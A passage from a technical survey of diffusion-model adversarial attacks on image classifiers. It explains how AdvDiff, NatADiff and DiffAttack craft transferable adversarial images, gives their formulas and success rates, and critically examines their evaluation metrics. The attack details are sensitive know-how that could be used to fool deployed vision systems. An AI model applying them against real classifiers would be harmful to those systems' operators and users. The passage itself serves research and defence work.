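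Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, give a compact account of the remaining steps. The diffusion model reaches $x_0$ through $T$ Gaussian steps, so one splits the victim distribution into $T$ equal factors, each raised to the power $1/T$, and attaches one to every step. The finished image is not yet available at step $t$, and the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ stands in for it. The same first-order expansion as before then gives

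$$p_{\text{vic}}(\hat x_0\mid y_a)^{1/T}\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;\approx\;\mathcal{N}\!\Bigl(\mu+\tfrac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\,g,\;\Sigma\Bigr),\qquad g=-\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\mathcal{L}(\hat x_0,y_a).$$

With cross-entropy as the loss, $-\mathcal{L}$ is the log-probability of the target label, so $g$ is the gradient that AdvDiff uses, except that the classifier's input is now the clean-image estimate. The ratio $c/T$ replaces $s$. If $c/T$ is 0.7, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 5 again give a shift of 0.035.

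This version handles the noise problem better, but it is still an approximation. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is roughly an average of the possible clean pictures, and the victim's probability for that average is not the same as the mean of its probabilities for the individual pictures. Choosing each step by its own factor also ignores how that choice affects the later factors. In a deterministic sampler, $\Sigma$ is zero here too. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, who use DDIM, instead add a perturbation with a fixed bound to the latent.

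Samples from the victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone help explain flipped labels. When Zhang and colleagues sampled digits this way, an ordinary classifier produced indistinct shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits of the target class. Strong guidance toward "3" from a robust classifier therefore tends to produce an actual 3, and the attack succeeds only if $p_{\text{dis}}$ is strong enough to keep the original digit legible. NatADiff, a 2025 attack, instead uses a prompt that names both the true and the wrong class.

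Zhang and colleagues also measured the trade-off with people. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, showed annotators each one beside its original, and asked which had been modified. At $c=5$, the attack fooled ResNet-50 84.5% of the time, and annotators picked the wrong picture in 31.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Raising $c$ to 20 increased the success rate to 91.3%, and average success against eight other or defended classifiers rose from 51.6% to 59.6%, but annotators' error rate fell to 25.4%. Natural Color Fool, an earlier attack that recolours photographs, reached 66.2% on those eight, but annotators mistook its pictures for the originals only 2.6% of the time, so its changes were much easier to spot than those of the guided attack.

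The method requires a separate round of fine-tuning for every photograph, which Zhang and colleagues name as its main limitation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues avoid this fine-tuning by starting from a DDIM inversion of the photograph.

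## Can guided sampling reproduce the mistakes classifiers make on real photographs?

Classifiers also mislabel many unaltered photographs. These natural adversarial examples contain no hidden pattern that smoothing or purification could remove, and they tend to fool several classifiers at once, as a transfer attack must. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) tried to generate such images with a diffusion model.

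### Photographs that need no attack

The standard collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong is ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues assembled it from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each candidate and deleted the picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and chose the final pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering and 80 made the final set.

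A newly trained ResNet-50 labels only 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, which is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the pictures. Adversarial training lowers this slightly, to 1.68%. More interestingly, other networks also do poorly. A ResNet-152 gets 6.1% right and DeiT-base, a transformer, 28.2%, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

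Many of the errors come from context. Classifiers associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, so they may output "shovel" for a snowy scene without one. Others come from the object itself, as when a classifier mistakes a digital clock for a calculator. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested the role of the background with object detectors, which locate the object before naming it. Their best detector reached 53.95% on ImageNet-A, well above the classifier it was built on. Background therefore seems to explain a large share of the errors, but not all.

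### How NatADiff builds a picture

*NatADiff* (ICLR 2026) addresses a problem with AdvDiff's guidance. An ordinary classifier's gradient tends to leave the picture looking almost as it would have without the attack. The diffusion model keeps the image natural while the classifier pushes it toward the nearest region with the wrong label, which is often only a change too small to see away. The result is close to a classic pixel attack on a generated picture. Collins and colleagues wanted the images to show visible features of the target class, so they made four changes.

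They gave the diffusion model a second prompt. If the true class is "tiger" and the target label is "toilet paper", one prompt is "tiger" and the other is "toilet paper and tiger". Let $v_y$ be the difference between the noise predictions with the first prompt and with an empty one, and let $v_{\text{both}}$ be the same difference for the second prompt. The guided prediction is then

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

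Collins and colleagues call the first three terms adversarial boundary guidance, and the last term is the classifier's contribution. The scales $\omega$ and $\rho$ are both 7.5. The share of the second prompt is set by $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.2 in the main experiments. Suppose the empty prompt predicts noise of 0.70 for one value, "tiger" predicts 0.74 and the second prompt predicts 0.69. Ordinary classifier-free guidance gives $0.70+7.5\times0.04=1.00$. Boundary guidance gives $0.70+0.8\times7.5\times0.04-0.2\times7.5\times0.01=0.925$, which shifts the result modestly away from a pure tiger.

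The gradient $g$ also differs from AdvDiff's. The classifier receives the decoded clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$, not a noisy latent, and sees it under $n$ different augmentations $\mathcal{T}_i$:

$$g=\nabla_{x_t}\log\sigma_{y_a}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\bigl(\mathcal{T}_i(\hat x_0)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $h$ gives the classifier's raw scores, and $\sigma_{y_a}$ turns their average into a probability for the target label. Pixel attacks are fragile under crops, rotations and shifts, so a pattern that works only in one exact position adds little to the average. A visible object, such as a roll of toilet paper, remains recognizable after all of these changes.

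The scale $s$ is 50 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.7 in AdvDiff, because $g$ is divided by its length. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 values, so a gradient of length 1 has a typical entry size of 1/128, which becomes about 0.4 when multiplied by 50. The division also keeps the guidance at full strength after the classifier outputs the target label, whereas AdvDiff's targeted guidance weakens.

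The last change is time-travel sampling. After a denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds fresh noise to return to the earlier noise level and takes the step again:

$$x_t\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(a\,x_{t-1},\,(1-a^2)I\bigr),\qquad a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

For a coarse step from $\bar\alpha=0.36$ to $0.64$, $a=0.75$. If that step brings a pixel to 0.76, the sampler draws a new starting value with mean 0.57 and standard deviation 0.66, then denoises again. *FreeDoM* (2023) used this repetition to make guidance work where it was otherwise too weak, and found that it helps more at some steps than at others. NatADiff runs each step between timesteps 800 and 500 (of 1,000) five times, so with a 200-step schedule, one picture takes about 440 denoising steps.

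*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that each repetition in time travel brings the samples closer to the correct distribution for that noise level, and lists adversarial gradients among the errors that time travel repairs. Time travel can still be used in an attack because the classifier's guidance, which starts at timestep 700, is applied again in each repetition. The changes that survive should be ones that fit the diffusion model's distribution of natural pictures.

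If the final image does not fool the surrogate, the sampler runs again with a larger $s$, for up to five attempts in total. For untargeted attacks, Collins and colleagues use a method they call similarity targeting, which picks the target label whose name is closest to the true class according to CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared space.

### Do the pictures fool other classifiers?

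In each run, Collins and colleagues used one of three surrogates to generate 2,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested the pictures on nine classifiers, including two adversarially trained ones. They also rebuilt AdvDiff's guidance on the same diffusion model. In the table, success rates are percentages, the transfer column averages them over the eight classifiers other than the surrogate, and "similar" means similarity targeting.

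| Surrogate | Attack | On surrogate | Transfer | Inception Score | FID to ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AdvDiff guidance, random target | 99.6 | 31.4 | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvDiff guidance, similar | 99.9 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50 | NatADiff, random target | 96.9 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50 | NatADiff, similar | 99.3 | 64.3 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |
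| Inception v3 | NatADiff, random target | 97.9 | 49.8 | 27.7 | 66.6 | 78.2 |
| Inception v3 | NatADiff, similar | 99.4 | 63.4 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 98.9 |
| ViT-H | NatADiff, random target | 98.5 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 88.0 | 93.5 |
| ViT-H | NatADiff, similar | 99.6 | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.9 | 96.2 |

The gain in transfer over AdvDiff's guidance is large. However, the 70.0% success rate for ViT-H, a large transformer, is misleading. Collins and colleagues found visible artifacts in those images and say the artifacts inflate the rate.

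The published baseline for the other rates is probably too low. It is the 5.7% of ordinary photographs that the nine classifiers mislabel, but NatADiff's pictures come from Stable Diffusion, which may draw the wrong thing for an ambiguous name such as "crane". A test of defenses hints at the true baseline. When Collins and colleagues averaged each classifier's output over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture, the success rate of AdvDiff's guidance with random targets fell from 99.6% to 35.2% on ResNet-50. The other eight classifiers still mislabelled between 25% and 33% of the pictures. These similar rates suggest that classifiers might misread nearly a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures without any attack. If so, NatADiff with random targets adds about 20 points to the error rate on unseen classifiers, rather than the 46 points calculated from the published baseline.

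The same test supports the diagnosis behind the method. Averaging over altered copies removed most of the effect of AdvDiff's guidance on the surrogate and cut PGD's success rate from 99.4% to 14.5%, but NatADiff with random targets still fooled ResNet-50 85.7% of the time. DiffPure lowered that rate further, to 56.3%.

NatADiff's lead over attacks that alter photographs depends on similarity targeting. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, one such attack, ACA, averages 49.6% on the other eight classifiers, close to NatADiff's 51.8% with random targets. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, ACA is slightly ahead of NatADiff with random targets. Similarity targeting adds more than ten points to NatADiff's average in both cases, but it often produces easy mistakes, such as confusing one dog breed with another, which Collins and colleagues list as a limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes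 of ImageNet-A to avoid such errors, because mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is less informative about a classifier than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.

An independent test produced similar transfer rates. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested NatADiff against eleven classifiers, always using a surrogate model different from the classifier under attack. The classifiers labelled 34.3% of the images correctly. Four adversarially trained classifiers had about the same accuracy, 34.5%.

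Stronger guidance from the classifier makes attacks succeed more often but moves the pictures further from ImageNet. In runs of only 50 pictures each, raising $s$ from 20 to 200 increased success on ResNet-50 from 38% to 96%, and the average over all nine classifiers from 33.6% to 66.9%. The FID to ImageNet rose from 233.5 to 319.0, while the Inception Score barely changed. Collins and colleagues conclude that the pictures became less diverse, as usually happens with classifier guidance. That is plausible, though a higher FID can also reflect other changes. With ViT-H as the surrogate, the Inception Score also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9, so the pictures themselves probably got worse in that case.

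### Do they resemble natural errors?

The main evidence is the FID to ImageNet-A. With random targets and ResNet-50, it drops from 92.4 with AdvDiff's guidance to 77.3 with NatADiff. With similarity targeting, NatADiff's FID is 95.9, worse than AdvDiff's. The version that transfers best on ResNet-50 therefore produces the images least like ImageNet-A, and the claim of resemblance depends on the random-target version.

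Boundary guidance contributes little. With $\mu=0$, which removes the double prompt, the FID to ImageNet-A is 78.9. Average success over all nine classifiers is 52.1%, compared with 56.8% at $\mu=0.2$ and 39.0% for AdvDiff's guidance. Most of the improvement must come from the other changes. Turning off the augmentations, for instance, lowers average success to 48.7% and raises the FID to ImageNet-A to 81.7, although it improves the Inception Score from 26.0 to 30.5.

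A low FID to ImageNet-A is also doubtful evidence of natural-looking errors. DiffAttack and ACA, which alter existing photographs, score 76.8 and 77.9. The photographs they start from score 94.7 before any attack, so the attacks must have lowered the distance, although Collins and colleagues attribute the low scores to the photographs. Among the ResNet-50 runs, the three attacks with the lowest Inception Scores are also the three closest to ImageNet-A. Both measures use an Inception network, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures that confuse classifiers. Any attack that confuses Inception may therefore move its pictures closer to ImageNet-A, whatever they look like to people.

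FID also depends on the number of pictures. With the same NatADiff settings, the FID to ImageNet is 66.5 for 2,000 pictures, 201.1 for 150 and 242.4 for 50. This makes the comparison with attacks on photographs less reliable, because those attacks started from a set of only 1,000 photographs.

Collins and colleagues also plotted ResNet-50's internal features for twelve pairs of classes and found that NatADiff's pictures clustered between the true class and the target. But ResNet-50 was the surrogate, so pictures made to cross its boundary would probably lie there anyway.

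In the snow example, the classifier outputs "shovel" because of the snow, which often appears with shovels. NatADiff's double prompt instead names the shovel itself. A prompt for a dog in snow, with no mention of a shovel, would imitate the error more closely.

### A tiger, toilet paper, or both?

When guided sampling is asked for two classes in one picture and both are visible, the classifier may not be wrong. Collins and colleagues define an adversarial image on the assumption that every image has one correct label, but a picture of a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper does not. To avoid this problem, Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise the classes and spend months removing pictures that showed more than one.

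The problem occurs in NatADiff. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 increases average success from 52.1% to 69.5% and improves the Inception Score from 26.1 to 32.0. But at high values some pictures contain both objects and others have flipped labels, and the automatic measures count both as successes. The safe value of $\mu$ also varies between pairs of classes. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they saw neither problem at that value when they inspected pictures by hand, and it gave the lowest FID to ImageNet-A.

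They then showed each of 22 people 60 pictures made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, drawn from 148 classes that are easy to recognise. Participants said whether each picture contained the true class, the target class or neither. They chose the true class 91% of the time, the target 7% and neither 2%. This is good evidence that most pictures still show the true class, although the 7% suggests that manual inspection missed some failures.

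The study doesn't settle the objection, because the reported answers have no category for "both". Someone who saw a tiger and a roll of toilet paper could reasonably have answered "tiger", and the picture would have counted as a valid adversarial example. The participants also knew which two classes to look for, and that makes a faint tiger easier to find.

Flipped labels matter more for transfer than for success on the surrogate. Almost any good classifier will label a clear picture of toilet paper "toilet paper", so nearly every flipped picture counts as a successful transfer. If the 7% is typical of the ResNet-50 runs, pictures that the classifiers labelled correctly could account for up to 7 of the 52 points of transfer with random targets.

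## How is a given photograph altered through its latent and attention maps?

A real photograph already contains the right object, so an attacker who starts from one doesn't need a diffusion model to draw it. The hard part is changing the picture enough to fool classifiers without spoiling it. DiffAttack, a transfer attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits the photograph's latent instead of its pixels. Alotaibi and Ahmed credit it as the first use of a diffusion model to make adversarial examples.

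### From photograph to latent and back

DiffAttack uses Stable Diffusion as it comes, without further training. For each photograph, the attacker does the following:

1. Encode the 224 by 224 photograph as a latent of 3,136 values.
2. Run the DDIM sampler backwards for 5 of its 20 steps, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the latent.
3. Apply null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt. DiffAttack needs it because it inverts without guidance but denoises with a guidance scale of 2.5.
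4. Denoise the latent for 5 steps, with the name of the true class as the prompt, and decode it. Compute a loss from the resulting picture and from the diffusion model's attention maps.
5. Carry the gradient of that loss back through the decoder and the 5 denoising steps, change the noisy latent slightly, and return to step 4. Stop after 30 rounds.

Unlike AdvDiff, DiffAttack changes only the latent from which denoising starts. The surrogate therefore receives only fully denoised pictures, which avoids AdvDiff's problem with half-noised ones. However, the attacker must backpropagate through the sampler, which takes about 14 GB of memory and half a minute per picture.

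DiffAttack sets no explicit limit on the change, but its optimiser loosely limits how far the latent can move. AdamW usually moves each value by at most about the learning rate, which is 0.01 here, so 30 rounds can shift a latent value by roughly 0.3. The pixels can change far more than in a classic pixel attack. In one example, Chen and colleagues report a largest pixel change of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 (16/255) for the pixel attacks shown alongside. The altered picture still looks like the original because the change follows the shapes in the scene instead of forming a fine grain.

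### A loss for the classifier and two for the attention maps

The quantity that the attacker minimises is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$, is the negative of the surrogate's cross-entropy for the true label. It falls as the surrogate's confidence in that label falls. If the confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 2.30, and the weighted sum falls by about 22.

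The second term concerns the diffusion model itself. When Stable Diffusion reconstructs a photograph of bananas and a pineapple, the cross-attention map for "pineapple" is brightest over the pineapple. The model can thus locate the object that the word names, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a second recognition system that the attack should also fool. They average the cross-attention maps for the class name over the denoising steps and minimise the variance of the result:

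$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}=\mathrm{Var}(\bar A),$$

where $\bar A$ is the averaged map. A low variance means that the word "dog" attracts about as much attention over the grass as over the dog.

Suppose the map for "dog" covers only four positions, with the dog at the top left:

$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.03\\0.02&0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean is 0.04. The variance is $(0.05^2+0.01^2+0.02^2+0.02^2)/4=0.00085$, which contributes 8.5 to the sum after weighting. The derivative with respect to each entry is $2(a-0.04)/4$, or 0.025 at the top left and between −0.005 and −0.01 elsewhere. Reducing the loss therefore lowers attention on the dog and raises it everywhere else. If the map becomes

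$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.04\\0.04&0.03\end{pmatrix},$$

the variance is 0.00005 and the weighted contribution is 0.5.

However, the attack can reduce this loss partly by weakening the word's influence everywhere, without spreading its attention. Halving every entry of the first map would cut its variance to a quarter, but the word's attention would still be concentrated on the dog. This is possible because the softmax divides attention among the words at each position, so the weights for one word need not add up to a fixed total over the picture.

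The third term keeps the layout. A self-attention map records, for each position, how strongly it responds to every other position. DiffAttack keeps an untouched copy of the inverted latent and penalises the squared distance between its self-attention maps, $S_{\text{fix}}$, and those of the latent under attack, $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}=\lVert S-S_{\text{fix}}\rVert_2^2.$$

For example, a patch of fur might give weights of 0.4 each to itself and another patch of fur, and 0.1 each to two patches of grass. If the attack changes these weights to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the squared distance is 0.04 and the weighted penalty is 4. Darkening both patches of fur in the same way might hardly change the weights. The loss therefore discourages moving or merging objects, but allows some change in their colour and texture.

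### How far back to invert

The number of inversion steps largely determines how much the attack can change the photograph. After one step, the latent still fixes almost every detail. After many steps, it is closer to pure noise, and a small change to it can alter the whole scene, because the early denoising steps set the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

The clean-image formula shows part of the effect. If the predicted noise stayed the same, a change of 0.1 in the noisy latent would become $0.1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in the clean one, which is 0.125 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and 0.167 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$. In practice the network's noise prediction also changes, and a deeper inversion gives it more steps to change over.

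Chen and colleagues measured the effect on image quality with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Unmodified photographs have an FID of 57.8 in this test.

| Inversion steps (of 20) | Self-attention loss | Adjusted empty prompt | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | no | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

Reducing the number of steps from 10 to 5 accounts for 31 points of the 36-point drop in FID. At 5 steps, the other two controls roughly halve the remaining distance from unmodified photographs, from 8.9 points to 4.5.

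How far a photograph moves toward noise depends on the share of the schedule that is inverted, not the number of steps. Five steps of a 10-step sampler go halfway to noise, and the researchers left that setting out of their results because it completely changed the structure of the pictures. When a photograph comes out too distorted at the usual setting, they invert it less far. Going from 5 steps to 4 makes the changes harder to see but lowers the success rate.

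*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attack, has a similar limit on inversion depth. It changes only the smooth, low-frequency part of the latent and allows an LPIPS of at most 0.14. Shallow inversion transferred less well, while 24 steps out of 50 exceeded the LPIPS limit. It uses 20 steps, or 40% of the schedule, compared with DiffAttack's 25%. Restricting the kind of change seems to permit somewhat deeper inversion, but pictures still degrade near the halfway point.

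Chen and colleagues call DiffAttack's changes imperceptible, but they measured them with FID and LPIPS rather than human judgements. Fazlija and colleagues list the paper among those that rely only on automatic measures, which predict human perception poorly. In their study with 346 participants, none of the three diffusion-based attacks they tested produced imperceptible images. The FID scores above are therefore good evidence that one setting distorts less than another, but they only weakly support the claim that people wouldn't notice the changes.

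### How well the pictures transfer

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and eleven classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average accuracy of the other ten fell from 89.4% to 39.2%. The best pixel attack in the comparison, S²I-FGSM, lowered it to 40.9%. S²I-FGSM randomly alters the picture's frequency spectrum before computing each gradient, so the attack depends less on one exact input. All the pixel attacks had a budget of 16/255, which is common for transfer attacks.

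The averages differ only slightly, but the gaps on individual networks are large and go in both directions. S²I-FGSM was much stronger against three older convolutional networks. For instance, it reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 9.2%, compared with 24.4% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack was stronger against all four transformers, by 8 to 16 points. The better choice therefore depends on which type of network the attacker expects to face.

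The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for nine surrogates. Accuracy, in percent, is averaged over the ten classifiers other than the surrogate, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The pixel attack shown is the best of five, or the best of two in the last three rows.

| Surrogate | Accuracy after DiffAttack | Accuracy after best pixel attack | DiffAttack FID | Pixel attack FID |
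|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 40.9 (S²I-FGSM) | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 49.0 (S²I-FGSM) | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5 | 49.9 (MI-FGSM) | 62.9 | 76.4 |
| Inception v3 | 65.4 | 58.4 (PI-FGSM) | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2 | 20.5 (S²I-FGSM) | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 40.6 (PI-FGSM) | 65.5 | 89.7 |
| ViT-B | 32.2 | 32.4 (S²I-FGSM) | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2 | 25.7 (S²I-FGSM) | 67.6 | 75.8 |
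| Mixer-B | 46.8 | 47.3 (PI-FGSM) | 64.2 | 85.5 |

DiffAttack transfers better from six of the nine surrogates, but by less than two points for four of them. Its FID is lower in every row. These results suggest that it transfers about as well as a good pixel attack and distorts the pictures less.

Pixel attacks also improve when combined. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, adding momentum and random input transformations to S²I-FGSM lowered the other classifiers' accuracy to 26.2%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack, but raised the FID to 104.5. When Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's structure controls, it lowered accuracy to 25.5% with an FID of 96.2. DiffAttack can thus match the combined attack at a similar level of distortion, but then loses the visual quality that was its main advantage.

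DiffAttack is most clearly weak when Inception v3 is the surrogate. Images it made to fool that model left the other classifiers with 65.4% accuracy, while two pixel attacks, PI-FGSM and MI-FGSM, left them with 58.4% and 60.6%. Chen and colleagues respond that DiffAttack has a far lower FID, which is true but does not explain the poor transfer. The surrogate seems to be much of the problem, since S²I-FGSM also transfers far worse from Inception v3 (67.8%) than from ResNet-50. Chen, Cheng and colleagues note that transfer attacks in general depend on how closely the surrogate and the victim align.

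The weakness persists in newer work. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, IDATA fooled the other ten classifiers 37.6% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for DiffAttack. (Pan and colleagues report 43.0% and 39.3% because they include Inception v3 itself in the averages.) With ResNet-50, the figures were 62.7% and 60.9%. The DiffAttack results for the ten classifiers are within 0.1 points of those in the original paper, so they were probably taken from that paper rather than measured again. With these surrogates, three years of work added only two or three points against ordinary classifiers. The gain against adversarially trained classifiers was larger. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA fooled four of them 62.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for DiffAttack.

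DiffAttack's results on other kinds of photograph are mixed. On pictures of birds, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reduced two other classifiers' accuracy to 18.0%. With SENet154 as the surrogate, it reduced accuracy only to 52.6%, and PI-FGSM did better, reducing it to 31.8%. Natural Color Fool, the recolouring attack, scored unusually well on birds, and Chen and colleagues found that this was mainly because colour distinguishes many of the species. Recolouring a sparrow can make it look like a different species of sparrow, so researchers may count an attack as successful when the classifier's new answer is correct.

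For the journal version, Chen and colleagues added 200 aerial images from the remote-sensing dataset UC Merced, which differ more from Stable Diffusion's training data. On these images, DiffAttack lowered the other classifiers' accuracy more than S²I-FGSM did with all four surrogates. With Swin-B as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 47.7%, compared with 81.0% for S²I-FGSM. With ViT-B, both attacks nearly failed, leaving accuracy at 86.7% and 87.8% respectively. The DiffAttack images had an FID of at least 133, compared with 97.4 for the unaltered ones, so the attack may also distort unfamiliar kinds of picture more.

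### Does purification remove the changes?

Because DiffAttack's images come out of a denoiser, they may still fool a classifier after a defense has cleaned them. Chen and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with two such defenses, DiffPure and NRP, which uses a network trained to remove adversarial changes. DiffPure raised accuracy by 13.9 points on DiffAttack's images, compared with 47.0 on S²I-FGSM's and 21.5 on PI-FGSM's. NRP raised accuracy on DiffAttack's images by only 2.3 points.

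These small recoveries support the claim that purification has less to remove. But DiffAttack was also weaker before any defense. Inception v3 still labelled 13.9% of its pictures correctly, compared with 0% for the pixel attacks. After DiffPure, accuracy was 27.8% on DiffAttack's pictures and 21.5% on PI-FGSM's, so the pixel attack was still stronger. An attack also doesn't need a diffusion model to withstand purification. DiffPure recovered 14.8 points of accuracy on Natural Color Fool's pictures, almost the same as on DiffAttack's.

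### Which part does the work?

The attention loss is DiffAttack's most distinctive idea, but it contributes little. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and measured the average accuracy of the other ten classifiers:

- Changing pixels directly, without a diffusion model, left 74.5%.
- Changing the latent without a prompt or the attention loss left 70.0%.
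- Adding the prompt brought this down to 66.5%.
- Adding the attention loss as well brought it to 65.4%.

The diffusion model and its prompt together account for eight points and the attention loss for about one. The difference is larger on four adversarially trained classifiers, where using the diffusion model without the attention loss lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 46.9%. All four are from the same Inception family as the surrogate, which may have helped the attack.

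The attention loss does not help against those four classifiers. In the paper's separate test of defenses, their average accuracy against the full method was 47.8%, one point higher than without the loss, and each of the four was slightly more accurate. The loss also weakens the attack on the surrogate, which labelled 13.9% of the pictures correctly with it and 10.9% without. Because the loss improved the attack by one point on some classifiers and weakened it by one point on others, these results are weak support for the idea that fooling the diffusion model's attention fools classifiers in general.

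The eight points attributed to the diffusion model are measured against a plain pixel attack with a budget of 16/255. Some other pixel attacks were much stronger with the same surrogate, and PI-FGSM's 58.4% is lower than any figure in the list. The ablation shows that optimising through a diffusion model beats a basic pixel attack, but not that it is the best way to improve one. All these tests used Inception v3, the surrogate from which DiffAttack transfers worst, so the proportions could differ for another surrogate.

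How much the prompt contributes is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2.5 made the attack transfer much better with little change in FID. Pan and colleagues, who used a scale of 1, found that raising it hardly affected IDATA's success but made its pictures less similar to the originals.

Adding a second surrogate classifier helps far more than the attention loss. With VGG-19 as the only surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of nine other classifiers to 40.1%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attention loss with ResNet-50 as a second surrogate, accuracy fell to 27.1% and FID improved slightly. Replacing the loss with CLIP lowered accuracy by only about one point more than the ordinary attack, so a model that links words to pictures may be a less useful addition than another network trained to classify. The attention loss does have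 the advantage of needing no extra model in memory.

### Masks, extra class names and chosen labels

Chen and colleagues also report several variations that failed. For example, they tried optimising the prompt's embedding instead of the latent, but the resulting pictures fooled few classifiers other than the surrogate.

Another idea was to leave the background untouched. The cross-attention map for the class name already shows roughly where the object is, so they scaled it to a maximum of 1, enlarged it to the size of the picture and used it as a mask $M$. The final picture was then

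$$x'\odot M+x\odot(1-M),$$

with the altered picture $x'$ over the object and the original $x$ elsewhere. In one variant, the mask was 1 wherever the map exceeded 0.5 and 0 everywhere else.

The masks halved LPIPS, from 0.126 to about 0.064, and preserved details such as the lettering on a hot-air balloon. But the other classifiers' accuracy rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%, which removed most of the benefit of using a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues suspect that classifiers also rely on the background, which would fit the snow and shovels of ImageNet-A. A simpler explanation is that a mask leaves less of the picture to change. The paper doesn't include a fair test, which would apply a mask of the same size to the background.

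They also tried to push the picture toward the surrogate's most likely mistakes. The prompt listed its top $N$ labels, and the loss lowered the first while raising the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-J(x',c_1)+J(x',c_2)+\dots+J(x',c_N),$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy for each label. A further term moved the cross-attention away from the first name and toward the rest. With five labels, the surrogate's own accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but the accuracy of the other classifiers rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. With two labels it rose to 70.4%.

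Chen and colleagues explain that requiring particular labels narrows the search. The formula adds another problem when $N=5$, because four wrong labels cannot all have a high probability. The loss is lowest when each has about a quarter, so the surrogate's prediction is split among them. The labels also come from the surrogate's ranking, and another network may rank them differently. NatADiff's similarity targeting, which did improve transfer, picks a label by the meaning of its name, without using the surrogate.

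Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, hardly transferred to other classifiers. Run against VGG-19 without the attention loss, DiffAttack produced the target label for 61.4% of the pictures on VGG-19 but only 0.1% on the other classifiers, where the best pixel attack reached 0.6%. Raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.1, increased DiffAttack's two rates to 99.8% and 3.7%, but FID rose to 147.2 and LPIPS to 0.508, both worse than in the failed ten-step inversion. The ordinary, untargeted attack from VGG-19 made the other classifiers wrong on 61.8% of the pictures, so untargeted attacks evidently transfer much more easily than targeted ones.

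## What did later attacks change to keep the picture's content?

DiffAttack keeps most of a photograph intact because it inverts the latent only a quarter of the way to noise. Inverting further lets an attacker change more of the picture, including the object that should keep its label. In Stable Diffusion, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.069 at the noisiest step, so by the same calculation as for DiffAttack, a shift of 0.1 in the fully noised latent could become about 1.5 in the clean one. Keeping changes to the latent small therefore doesn't protect the label the way keeping pixel changes small does.

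Inversion errors add to the problem because they accumulate over more steps when the inversion is longer. If the reconstruction is poor, the photograph has changed before the attack begins.

### Searching from full noise

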